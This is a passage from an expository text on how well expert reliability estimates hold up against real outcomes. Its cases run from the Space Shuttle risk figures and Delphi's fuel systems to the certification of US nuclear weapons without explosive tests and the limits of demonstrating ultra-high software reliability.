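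Some systems had no reliability estimate to compare with their service record. Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically did not calculate failure probabilities for new dams, even though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. That historical rate would have been a better starting point than the engineers' certainty.

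### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and NASA's managers the lower ones. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986, described the disagreement in an appendix to its report. He observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

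The two groups also reasoned differently. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because that count included early flights, in which designers discover their mistakes, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. He wrote that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Managers replied that the count came from uncrewed rockets and that a crewed vehicle must have a probability of success very close to one, but this requirement is not evidence that the shuttle met it.

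Rae and Alexander (2017) argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgement in safety, that experts' estimates can be accurate only if they agree. Shuttle risk estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 therefore could not both be accurate, whatever happened in flight. The disagreement did not show which was wrong, and the service record was slow to show it. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% at a risk of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at 1 in 100,000, so the successes gave the managers' lower figure hardly any support and were not proof of safety.

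The loss changed the comparison at once. One loss in 25 flights is nearly 800 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. NASA lost *Columbia* on the 113th flight, in 2003, and retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk was the same on every flight, the probability of exactly two losses in 135 is:

| Risk per flight | Chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
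|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About one in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.5% |

The record is about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers', but almost equally likely under 1 in 50 and 1 in 100. The 90% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22, so thirty years of flying ruled out the managers' figure but did not narrow the risk to within a factor of ten.

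The boosters give a narrower check on Feynman's reasoning. Each shuttle flew with two, so 270 flew in all, and one failed, on *Challenger*. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of no more than one failure in 270 would be 25%. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, which he doubted anyone could achieve, the chance of at least one failure would be 24%. The record is therefore consistent with both his figure of 1 in 100 and the lower one.

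NASA also commissioned formal risk assessments, which combined component data, fault trees and expert judgement. One by the contractor SAIC in 1995 put the median risk of losing the vehicle at 1 in 145 per flight. This was close to a real forecast, because NASA had yet to fly most of its 1995 missions and the 62 that followed from 1996 onwards. *Columbia* was lost on one of those 62 flights. At 1 in 145, the chance of at least one loss in 62 flights is about 35%, so a loss was unsurprising. At the managers' old figure, the chance would have been about 0.06%.

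The assumption of constant risk is doubtful, because NASA redesigned the booster joints after *Challenger* and changed the external tank's foam after *Columbia*. Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts estimated the risk at about 1 in 90 per flight. They then applied the same model to the parts and practices of the early flights and estimated about 1 in 10. They concluded that the risk had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights, and that it had dropped in steps after major redesigns, not steadily with experience.

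At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the expected number of losses in those 25 flights is 2.5. There was one, and the chance of one or none is 27%. That is compatible with the estimate, but it is not an independent check, because the analysts already knew about both accidents and had built their causes into the model. The 22 flights after *Columbia* are a slightly better test. None ended in a loss, which has a probability of 78% if the risk was 1 in 90 per flight and 10% if it was 1 in 10. This is modest evidence that the risk had fallen, but it does not confirm the 1 in 90 estimate, since 22 flights without a loss would be even more probable at 1 in 1,000.

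### Delphi's fuel systems

The comparison at the car parts maker Delphi involves cheaper products, more units and no disasters. Delphi's engineers used PREDICT to estimate the reliability of fuel systems that existed only as designs. *Characterizing Reliability During a Product Development Program* (Kerscher, Booker and colleagues, 2000) gives the starting estimates for a subsystem with three components. Managers and colleagues had picked the experts for their knowledge of the parts. Teams working on the design answered before those working on manufacturing. The participants in the design sessions then all reviewed the results together.

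Converted into failures per 10,000 vehicles in the first 12 months, the estimates are:

| Item | Optimistic end of the 90% range | Median | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Component B | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Component C | 1 | 11 | 240 |
| Whole subsystem | 2 | 15 | 277 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from component C, so Delphi's engineers could see where to spend their test budget before they had any hardware, which is useful even if the median turns out to be wrong. The range for the subsystem is wider still at 100,000 miles, from 6 to 1,206 failures per 10,000.

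Booker and colleagues write that by 2000 they had followed five Delphi systems and had test data on some failure modes, components, subsystems and systems with which to judge the experts' accuracy. They call the results positive, but they developed PREDICT themselves, and one of them is a Delphi engineer. They also cite a national technology prize and praise from programme managers. The praise is good evidence that engineers found the method helpful, but not that its probabilities were accurate.

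The 90% range, from 2 to 277 returns per 10,000 vehicles, is also so wide that the actual result could easily fall inside it even if the median of 15 was far off. For example, 250 returns would be inside the range but would still be a serious warranty problem. A small test could not have settled much either, because the chance that 40 subsystems would all pass was 94% if the median was right and 33% at the pessimistic end of the range.

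Five systems are also too few to show whether the ranges are accurate. If the 90% ranges were accurate, all five later results would fall inside them 59% of the time. If the ranges really contained the result only 70% of the time, all five would still fall inside 17% of the time. A convincing check would need the original ranges and later results for dozens of components, published by somebody with no stake in the method. Delphi probably had most of this data, since every vehicle under warranty is in effect a test.

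According to Booker and colleagues, the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos regarded Delphi's successes as its own, because it would never get comparable test data. Those successes are weak evidence that the method works for weapons. Delphi's engineers based part of their model on warranty records of earlier systems and saw new results every few years, while weapons experts have neither advantage. Delphi's success may support the procedure itself, but the accuracy of the experts who use it depends on what they have had a chance to learn.

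### Why service records settle so little

Some failures are so rare that even a very large service record hardly tests estimates of their frequency. In 2008 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1829, in which a panel of experts estimated how often the pipes and other pressure-bearing parts of a reactor's cooling system would break. The panel used operating experience, fracture calculations and its members' knowledge of plants. For the largest breaks, the panel's main combined estimate was well below one break per million reactor-years.

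The staff found that the group's answer depended more on the averaging method than on anything else they varied. They used geometric means, and arithmetic means gave much higher frequencies. For example, if one expert estimates 1 in 100 million a year and another estimates 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean is about 3 in 10 million and the arithmetic mean is about 5 in a million, 16 times as high.

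American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without such a break. The chance of no break in that time is 99.8% at the lower of these two frequencies and 97.5% at the higher, so operating experience gives no reason to prefer either mean, and the regulator has to choose on other grounds. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of processing expert judgements do better than simple ones, but both means are simple averages, so this finding does not help the regulator choose between them.

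Design changes also make it harder to compare estimates with later results. Engineers use a reliability estimate to find and fix weak points, so the product that goes into service is not the one they assessed. If Delphi's engineers had redesigned component C because of its poor range and then seen few failures, the original estimate would look too pessimistic even if it had been exactly right for the old design. Similarly, each shuttle accident led to changes that made the earlier flights a worse guide to the later ones. Analysts can update the estimate with every change, as PREDICT does, but each version then has only a short record of its own.

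The cases available for comparison are not a fair sample. The two estimates of shuttle failure that Feynman reported became famous because a shuttle exploded. Estimates for systems that work are rarely investigated, so an optimistic one may never be challenged. Accidents therefore expose bad estimates far more often than good ones, while developers who report on their own methods tend to report the good ones.

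Companies may also avoid the tests that would check their reliability estimates. Kerscher and colleagues explain that a reliability demonstration is often the first large test of a new product, and that the company plans it assuming few or no failures. The test usually reveals several weak spots, sometimes too late to fix them before production. Managers who suspect that their product is unreliable naturally resist running the test, so the estimates that most need checking are the least likely to be checked.

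Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where the experts understand the local causes of an event well, and that it is weakest where there is little relevant history and the causes are obscure. The cases here fit that view only loosely. Soil failure is well studied, yet seven eminent engineers gave ranges that were too narrow, whereas the shuttle engineers' rough estimate of 1 in 100 was broadly consistent with the record of 135 flights. The range safety officer based his figure on the outcomes of 2,900 other rockets, which took no special understanding of how a booster fails.

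## Assessing nuclear weapons without nuclear explosive tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon by exploding it in 1992, so for more than thirty years its designers have had no new explosions to compare with their estimates. In 1993, Congress and the president set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep the existing weapons reliable without such tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs the programme, and three laboratories do most of the technical work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are responsible for the explosive package, which produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia is responsible for the parts that arm and fire it.

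Sandia can usually test enough of its components to use ordinary statistics. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains why the explosive package is harder to assess. The stages of its operation depend closely on each other and happen very quickly at extreme temperatures and pressures, so engineers cannot reproduce some of them outside a nuclear explosion.

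### What the laboratories still have

The United States carried out about 1,000 nuclear tests before the moratorium. Most measured broad results such as the total energy released, and only a few measured the uncertainty in a particular part of the process. Los Alamos National Laboratory still starts each year's assessment from these records, and its *foundation of stockpile confidence* describes a classified library with tens of millions of items.

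Even in the testing era, the laboratories rarely tested the complete weapon under conditions like those of real use. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that almost every test involved compromises, some of them extensive, and that there were never enough tests for statistical analysis. He concludes that certifying a weapon was always a matter of expert judgement, with the tests as one input.

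The laboratories add new evidence by sampling ageing weapons each year and running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes three kinds of experiment. In hydrodynamic experiments, explosives compress a substitute metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Subcritical experiments use real plutonium but do not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. In the third kind, lasers and electrical pulses briefly produce temperatures and pressures like those in a weapon. Each kind covers only part of what happens in a nuclear explosion.

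Simulations connect the experiments to the old nuclear tests. According to Miller, the laboratories' computers are about ten million times as powerful as they were thirty years ago. Designers once had to adjust a simulation separately for each test, sometimes within a single family of designs. Now they can often match a whole category of weapons with little adjustment, although no single approach yet matches the entire test record. This is progress because errors in a simulation are harder to miss when designers adjust it less to fit the tests.

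Miller describes how, from the 1960s, simulations of past tests seemed to show that energy was not conserved, a problem that physicists explained only decades later. The episode shows that the programme can solve old puzzles without new tests, but also that designers relied for decades on simulations they knew to be missing something.

### Margin, uncertainty and their ratio

In 2001, the laboratories began to use quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to organise all this evidence. They list the points in the weapon's operation at which it could fail, which they call performance gates. For each gate, they choose a measurable quantity and find the threshold it must pass.

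*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written by Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) for JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, uses a petrol engine to explain a gate. If the spark has enough energy, the fuel ignites, and a stronger spark makes almost no difference to the power. Just below the threshold, the power falls off a "cliff".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate of the spark's energy is $V=50$ millijoules and the best estimate of the threshold is $T=20$. The margin $M$ is the distance between them. The spark might be up to 10 millijoules weaker than expected, which is $U_1$, and the threshold might be up to 5 higher than expected, which is $U_2$. Then

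$$M=V-T=30,\qquad U=U_1+U_2=15,\qquad \frac{M}{U}=2$$

Even the weakest credible spark, at 40 millijoules, exceeds the highest credible threshold, at 25 millijoules. A ratio above one always means there is such a gap.

Engineers can use the ratio to compare gates and to track one gate over time. If a second gate has a ratio of 1.2, they should probably work on that one first. They can increase its margin, for example with a stronger part, or do experiments to reduce its uncertainty.

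### Why the ratio is not a probability

A ratio of 2 does not give the chance that the spark will ignite the fuel. That depends on what the engineers mean by "up to 10 millijoules weaker" and on the shape of the distributions. The table shows four readings of the same numbers, assuming that the errors in the spark and the threshold are independent:

| Meaning of $U_1$ and $U_2$ | Chance that the spark is too weak |
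|---|---|
| Absolute limits | None |
| Two standard deviations of normal distributions | About 1 in 25 million |
| One standard deviation of normal distributions | About 1 in 270 |
| Ranges that are right 68% of the time, with long tails | About 1 in 12 |

The last row uses the Lorentzian distribution, which Eardley and colleagues mention as an example with long tails. One standard deviation of a normal distribution also covers the true value 68% of the time, so the last two rows differ only in how often large errors occur. Engineers seldom have enough data to tell such distributions apart, because large errors are rare.

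Ratios closer to one are less reassuring. If the margin in the example were only 15 millijoules, the ratio would be one. The chance of failure would be about 9% if the uncertainties were one standard deviation and 0.4% if they were two.

The ratio also depends on the conventions for combining uncertainties and defining the margin. Adding $U_1$ and $U_2$ is cautious because it assumes both errors are at their worst together. Engineers who treat the errors as independent usually take the square root of $U_1^2 + U_2^2$, which gives 11.2 instead of 15 and raises the ratio from 2 to 2.7. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty, which gives the same engine a margin of 15 and a ratio of 1.

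A weapon has to pass many gates. With 20 independent gates like the one in the third row, the chance of at least one failure would be about 7%. Real gates are not independent, because a narrow pass at one can make the next harder to pass. NNSA's scientific advisers reported in 2004 that they had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for combining all the margins and uncertainties into one overall probability, according to the 2006 GAO report. QMU therefore did not produce a single probability for the explosive package of the kind that methods for combining component tests produce.

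### Three reviews of the method

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. Managers at NNSA and the laboratories told them it was mainly a way to set priorities and explain decisions, while scientists and designers disagreed about what it was. Some thought statistics were fundamental to it. Some senior designers feared it would favour simulations over an understanding of the old tests, and some younger ones expected to spend their time searching for "impossibly quantitative answers to ill-posed questions". The reviewers wanted a formal process for finding every failure mode, and they wanted the same method used for all weapons.

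They also separated reliability, which analysts may be able to quantify, from the confidence that the president needs from the laboratories. They wrote that confidence "is not a number like M/U". The distinction is sensible, but it means that a president who accepts the laboratories' confidence is relying on the people who express it.

In 2006 GAO found that the laboratories still applied QMU differently. Livermore started from credible ways a weapon might fail, and Los Alamos started from the stages of an explosion. They also calculated and combined uncertainties differently. The paper that introduced QMU in 2003 required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", without defining the word. NNSA reported that its work on QMU was 10% complete at the end of the 2004 fiscal year, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured this. NNSA replied that the laboratories had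 already put QMU into effect and that GAO gave them too little credit.

In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council published the fullest evaluation of quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Congress had asked whether QMU could be used to assess a proposed replacement warhead without a nuclear explosive test. The committee judged QMU sound and valuable, and recommended that the laboratories use it more. But it stressed that QMU cannot be reduced to a set of formulas, because experts have to judge the uncertainties, and that it does not replace older methods of assessment.

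The committee gave five reasons why the simulation codes are inexact:

- They leave out some physical processes, possibly including important ones that nobody has recognised.
- They represent others only crudely.
- Even the largest computers cannot solve the best available equations finely enough for the answer to stop changing.
- The data that go into the equations, such as the properties of materials, are imprecise.
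- There are few experimental results to compare with the output.

Errors in the physics models and errors in the numerical calculations are hard to separate. The laboratories represented the least understood physics by four adjustable parameters, called knobs, which they set to match old tests. If the calculation is too coarse, the fitted knobs can compensate for the resulting error, and scientists may then mistake a numerical error for a flaw in the physics. This is another form of the model discrepancy problem.

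The laboratories put most of their effort into varying a code's inputs and recording how the output changed. As with the heated mirrors, the spread of the results depends on which inputs the analysts vary and over what range. The committee saw calculations that treated every value in an input's range as equally likely, and doubted that the shape of the resulting distribution meant much.

The committee found that the list of performance gates was incomplete, as were the margins and uncertainties for the listed gates. An unlisted gate has no ratio of margin to uncertainty, so a table of high ratios can omit a gate at which the weapon could fail. Old tests gave limited help with the thresholds that the laboratories had identified, because designers had rarely tested a weapon close to failure.

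The laboratories also had not agreed whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two, so the same ratio of $M$ to $U$ could correspond to very different chances of failure. In the spark example, that choice changes the chance of failure by a factor of about 90,000. In its summary, also published by the National Research Council, the committee asked NNSA and the laboratories to agree on terms and issue written guidance, which they lacked. It also asked them to report $M$ and $U$ for every critical gate in the annual assessment. It did not want a single method for estimating uncertainty, because comparing different methods can reveal errors.

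Because there is so little data on the explosive package, Livermore and Los Alamos cannot count on their methods agreeing as closely as the Sandia and Los Alamos methods did on the fictional system of 2009.

### How close is close enough

The committee thought that the laboratories could, in principle, certify a new design without nuclear tests if it was "close" enough to tested ones. But there is no accepted measure of closeness. Two designs can have similar dimensions and still differ in the one respect that affects a threshold. An analyst can measure a simulation's error against past tests, but its error in a new case is unknown until someone tests that case. The committee concluded that experts would have to rely heavily on experience to judge whether a design was close enough.

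Congress removed funding for the replacement warhead from the 2008 budget, but the question has returned. Miller writes that the programme is beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones but remain within a well-tested range. Deciding whether a design is within that range requires the same judgement of how close it is to tested designs. NNSA also had to decide how many small changes make an old weapon a new one. By 2007 it had warned that repeated refurbishment would gradually take weapons further from the tested designs.

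### Experts without test experience

Until 1992, explosive tests checked weapons and also trained designers, who could compare their predictions with the results. A designer who was 30 at the last test is now about 64. Several designers told the National Academies committee that their judgement rested on experience of these tests, and the committee warned that the number of people with it would fall unless the laboratories kept attracting good staff and giving them demanding projects.

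Eardley and colleagues proposed to measure how reliable the experts had been by how often a test result had confounded the people who planned the test. They counted nearly 1,200 US tests since 1945 and guessed, from informal conversations, that this had happened about 24 times, or in 2% of tests. They suggested that a historian with no connection to the weapons programme should count these cases properly and publish the result.

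The proposal is attractive because it uses outcomes instead of the experts' own statements of confidence. If the guess of 24 is right, sampling error is small, with a 90% range of roughly 1.4% to 2.8%. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate still applies. The reviewers thought 2% was probably too high for modern weapons, because the laboratories had analysed these more carefully than earlier ones. But the experts in that record corrected their ideas after every test, which today's designers cannot do. The rate also comes from a group with long experience of explosive tests, so it is weak evidence about a group without it.

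Nuclear explosive tests have partial substitutes. Eardley and colleagues wanted the laboratories to put unexpected test results into a searchable database and use it to train new designers. Designers can also predict the results of hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments before seeing them, and analysts could use those predictions as calibration questions. Good scores would be useful evidence of the designers' judgement, but they would not cover the stages of an explosion that the experiments cannot reach.

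Miller's main concern about the laboratories is overconfidence, and he asks whether the people who judge the weapons know the limits of their own knowledge. The record of scored expert panels gives reason to take this concern seriously. He hopes that difficult projects such as the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's laser laboratory, will teach designers to question their assumptions. Scientists there first ignited fusion fuel in December 2022. According to Miller, the National Academies had privately put the odds at about even.

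Training also requires money and planning. In 2024, NNSA drew up a twenty-year plan that identified 46 investments in scientific facilities, many of which are decades old. In July 2026, GAO reported that NNSA had collected estimates of the staff, equipment and materials the laboratories would need but had not fully assessed them. GAO recommended that it do so, and in its comments NNSA outlined the steps it would take.

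### The annual assessment

US law requires a formal judgement on the weapons every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for nuclear operations, each report on the weapons' safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness. Their reports go through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to the president and Congress. The directors also state whether a nuclear test is necessary.

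Miller describes how a director forms this opinion. The teams responsible for each weapon present their results, and the director questions them closely. A team from the other design laboratory and an internal "red team", whose job is to find faults, separately review the same weapon. Strategic Command has its own panel of experts. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that Sandia uses three independent teams to look for anything the main assessment has missed.

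These teams reason independently but share most of their evidence, and Miller notes that their assessments all rely on one set of data. Their reviews are therefore better at catching errors in the analysis than gaps in the data. If an important measurement is wrong or a failure mode has never appeared in any test, every team may miss it, just as the seven embankment engineers all missed the true height.

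*Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, by Goodman and Mallin, reports that the laboratories completed the 2025 assessment on 22 September that year. In May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that the directors and the commander had again certified the weapons as reliable, according to the Russian state agency TASS. ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) also reports that he said explosive tests were not needed.

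### Ageing plutonium

Plutonium decays radioactively, which slowly changes the metal in a weapon's core, or pit. No one has tested a weapon with a pit as old as the oldest now in service, so estimates of a pit's lifetime come from experiments on aged material and simulations.

JASON (2026), in a study that Congress required, defines a pit's lifetime as the point when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a particular weapon. Lifetime therefore depends on the weapon as well as on the metal. Suppose the engine's spark weakens by 0.2 millijoules a year and the uncertainty stays at 15 millijoules. If the owner requires a ratio of margin to uncertainty of at least 1.5, the ignition system lasts about 38 years. If the owner accepts 1.2, it lasts 60 years. An ignition system that starts with a 60-millijoule spark lasts about 88 years at the stricter limit, although its parts age at the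 same rate.

JASON's emphasis has changed over time. The campaign group SRS Watch quotes JASON's 2006 finding that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. *Pit Aging* (2019), a short letter from JASON, urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible while research continued. According to a GAO summary, NNSA adopted a ten-year research plan in 2021, by which time most pits were nearly 30 years old or older.

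Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026) reports that the 2026 study found pits were "aging slowly", although NNSA has observed some effects since 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) cites the study as evidence against an urgent need for new pits, and criticises NNSA for trying to withhold the unclassified summary. The finding weakens the case for new pits based on ageing, but it does not settle whether to build a factory, because that decision also depends on how long construction takes and how serious it would be to discover a problem without one.

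### The argument over resuming tests

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries. Wright said soon afterwards that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In May 2026, he told the Senate that the president might still want an explosive test for reasons other than reliability. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that a State Department official argued in August that suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing for an explosive test. Other countries' actions may affect policy, but they are not evidence of whether American weapons work.

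Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, makes a technical case for testing as well as a political one. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026), he argues that all nuclear tests, even very small ones, help to assess reliability. He presented historical evidence at a December 2025 symposium, published in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026). The evidence comes from a 1987 report by George Miller and two Livermore colleagues, and concerns an earlier pause in U.S. testing, from 1958 to 1961. Four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve, and many warheads of one type would have failed to explode properly.

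The pause in testing that ended in 1961 is the best historical comparison available, because designers relied on their judgement during it and later found that they had been partly wrong. It is an imperfect guide to the present. Miller argues that most of those problems arose early in the development of modern weapons and are very unlikely to recur. Designers in 1961 also had far weaker simulations and fewer past tests to compare them with.

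Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official, gave more recent examples at the symposium. A type of warhead still in service failed a test before 1992 for unexplained reasons. Engineers changed the design and the servicing procedures, but because of the moratorium they could not test whether this had fixed the fault. In another warhead, they disabled a suspect moving part instead of repairing and testing it, which removed an option. Scheber added that the old tests mostly explored new ideas and were not designed to check today's simulations.

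Miller's answer to the general argument is that tests never established reliability statistically. The zero-failure formula supports this claim. Showing even 90% reliability with 90% confidence would take 22 successful tests of each type, or 198 explosions for the nine types in service in 2006. That is about a fifth of all the nuclear tests the United States has carried out. Eardley and colleagues also concluded that resumed testing could not make the record large enough for statistical confidence.

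But a test can be valuable even without a large sample. The unexplained failure that Scheber describes resembles the National Academies' case of uniform devices, where one realistic test would nearly settle whether the devices work. Miller says that the laboratories have judged such risks to be minimal and that a test would hardly reduce them. Miller may be right, but this view relies on the same judgement that the test would check.

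Miller argues more convincingly that a few demonstration tests would not correct overconfidence. Suppose designers put the chance of a flaw at 1% when it is really 10%. A test would succeed 99% of the time if they were right and 90% of the time if they were wrong, so a success would barely distinguish the two cases and might even make them more confident. Miller believes that designers would learn humility from a large programme with difficult new designs and real failures, but he considers it unnecessary and too expensive.

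He estimates the cost from the 1985 testing budget, which would be about $1.6 billion today, or half of what NNSA spends on research, testing and engineering. That budget paid for a full programme, so it probably overstates the cost of the one or two tests that others have in mind. Scheber suggests a separate fund so that test preparations do not take money from existing research. The United States keeps the ability to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision.

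Other opponents give more weight to how foreign governments would respond. Goodman and Mallin, two retired US officials, argue that Russia and China have carried out fewer tests than the United States and would learn more from new ones. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, said at the symposium that he supports the moratorium until the annual assessment indicates that a test is necessary.

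His position depends on the annual assessment being able to recognise that need. Schneider doubts that it can, because he thinks the process has become partly political and the laboratories have an interest in their existing programme. George Miller spent his career at one of those laboratories, but he told Congress in 1992 that giving up tests would be imprudent, and he has since changed his mind because of the programme's results. Most of those results are classified. He recommends that an outside panel with access to all of the data review the basis for confidence in the weapons, as a panel last did in 1999. The panel could also count the surprising test results, a task that Eardley and colleagues left to a historian.

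## The limits of inference when full-system tests are few

A handful of explosive tests could not establish the reliability of a nuclear weapon. Many systems that engineers can test freely have the same problem, because the reliability they need is so high. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the figure as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

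### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, by the zero-failure formula. A fleet with a 10% chance of one failure flies about 100 million hours in its 30-year life, so even its complete service record would supply about a thirtieth of the evidence needed.

In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion. Both papers are about software, but any complex system can contain hidden design faults. Their shared argument has three premises:

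1. Confidence in a failure rate has to come either from running the system or from what engineers knew before they ran it.
2. Nobody can run the system for long enough.
3. Prior knowledge strong enough to make up the difference would need evidence of its own, which is just as hard to get.

It follows that nobody can know, before a system enters service, that it meets such a requirement, even if it does.

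For the second premise, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear does not improve reliability enough. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and improve the program less.

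Littlewood and Strigini imagine an engineer who wants at least an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the engineer reaches an even chance only by starting from a prior that already gives 46%, because a test without failure adds just four percentage points.

Such a prior might come from a good record with the same design methods. If a company initially knew nothing about its methods and then succeeded on ten projects out of ten, the chance of success on the next would be 11 in 12, which is far from certainty. Even to count those projects as successes, the company would have to know that the ten systems had achieved a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

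Butler and Finelli describe an exception. If a system has to respond only once a day, and testing one response takes a tenth of a second, engineers can run the equivalent of ten billion hours of operation in about 16 months. A flight control system responds ten or more times a second, so its tests cannot be sped up this way. Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), after faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment represents reality faithfully and detects every failure.

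A better reply is to accept the argument and design the system so that nobody needs the extreme claim. *Design for validation*, which discusses the computer-controlled Airbus A320, recommends designing systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the case of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, which had a computer-based protection system and a simpler hardware one, either of which could act alone. The computer-based system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the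 hardware system. Long, realistic tests after the reactor was licensed supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

Other specialists conclude that certifiers should drop numerical reliability targets and require good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that this leaves the uncertainty in place and only stops people from stating it. If a new aircraft is beneficial enough to fly without proof that its failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours, they would rather the authorities said so openly. They also deny proposing a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

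### When the prior decides the answer

Even when the reliability requirement is more modest, the estimate after a few tests still depends mostly on the prior. A short run of successes, like the shuttle's first 24 flights, is probable under every reliability value that the experts take seriously, so experts who disagreed before the tests will still disagree afterwards.

In the table, two engineers use beta priors for the chance that a valve fails. The optimist's prior has a mean of one failure in 1,000 demands (parameters 1 and 999), and the pessimist's has a mean of one in 10 (parameters 1 and 9).

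| Tests without a failure | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.099% | 5% | 50 |
| 100 | 0.091% | 0.91% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.099% | 2 |

If one of the first ten tests fails, the estimates become about 0.2% and 10%, which still differ by a factor of 50. The optimist had given only a 1% chance to any failure in ten tests, so this result ought to make the optimist question the prior itself, which the updating formula takes as given.

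Experts can disagree widely about the reliability of the same system. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked 12 specialists to judge one safety function over four rounds, which included a presentation, extra information and a discussion. Three of them gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100, but the average estimate among these nine was still about one in 100, because they gave the remaining 10% probability to much higher failure rates. Analysts can also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bement and colleagues expect an analyst who accepts only hard data to calculate a "dramatically different" reliability from one who also uses models.

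However, the disagreement matters only if it changes the decision. If a 0.9% chance of failure is acceptable, 100 successful tests are enough for both the optimist and the pessimist. Engineers can work this out before they pay for the tests. If the pessimist's estimate would still be too high after as many successful tests as they can afford, the decision depends on whose prior they believe.

Another option is to agree on a neutral prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the test driving that assisted and automated vehicles need. An international standard lets carmakers do less test driving if they have expert knowledge of similar systems, but there is no standard method for turning that knowledge into a prior. The review recommends a flat prior until there is one.

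This settles the argument by discarding what the experts know. There is also more than one candidate for a neutral prior. Jeffreys' prior, which many statisticians regard as uninformative, puts more weight than the flat prior on failure rates near zero. If no events are observed, using it instead of the flat prior reduces the distance needed to reach 95% probability that the failure rate is below a given limit by about 36%, without any new evidence about the vehicle.

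### Shared causes and missing failure modes

Analysts usually calculate very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones. This is valid only if the failures are independent, and the total failure probability will be wrong if the analysts have missed an important failure mode.

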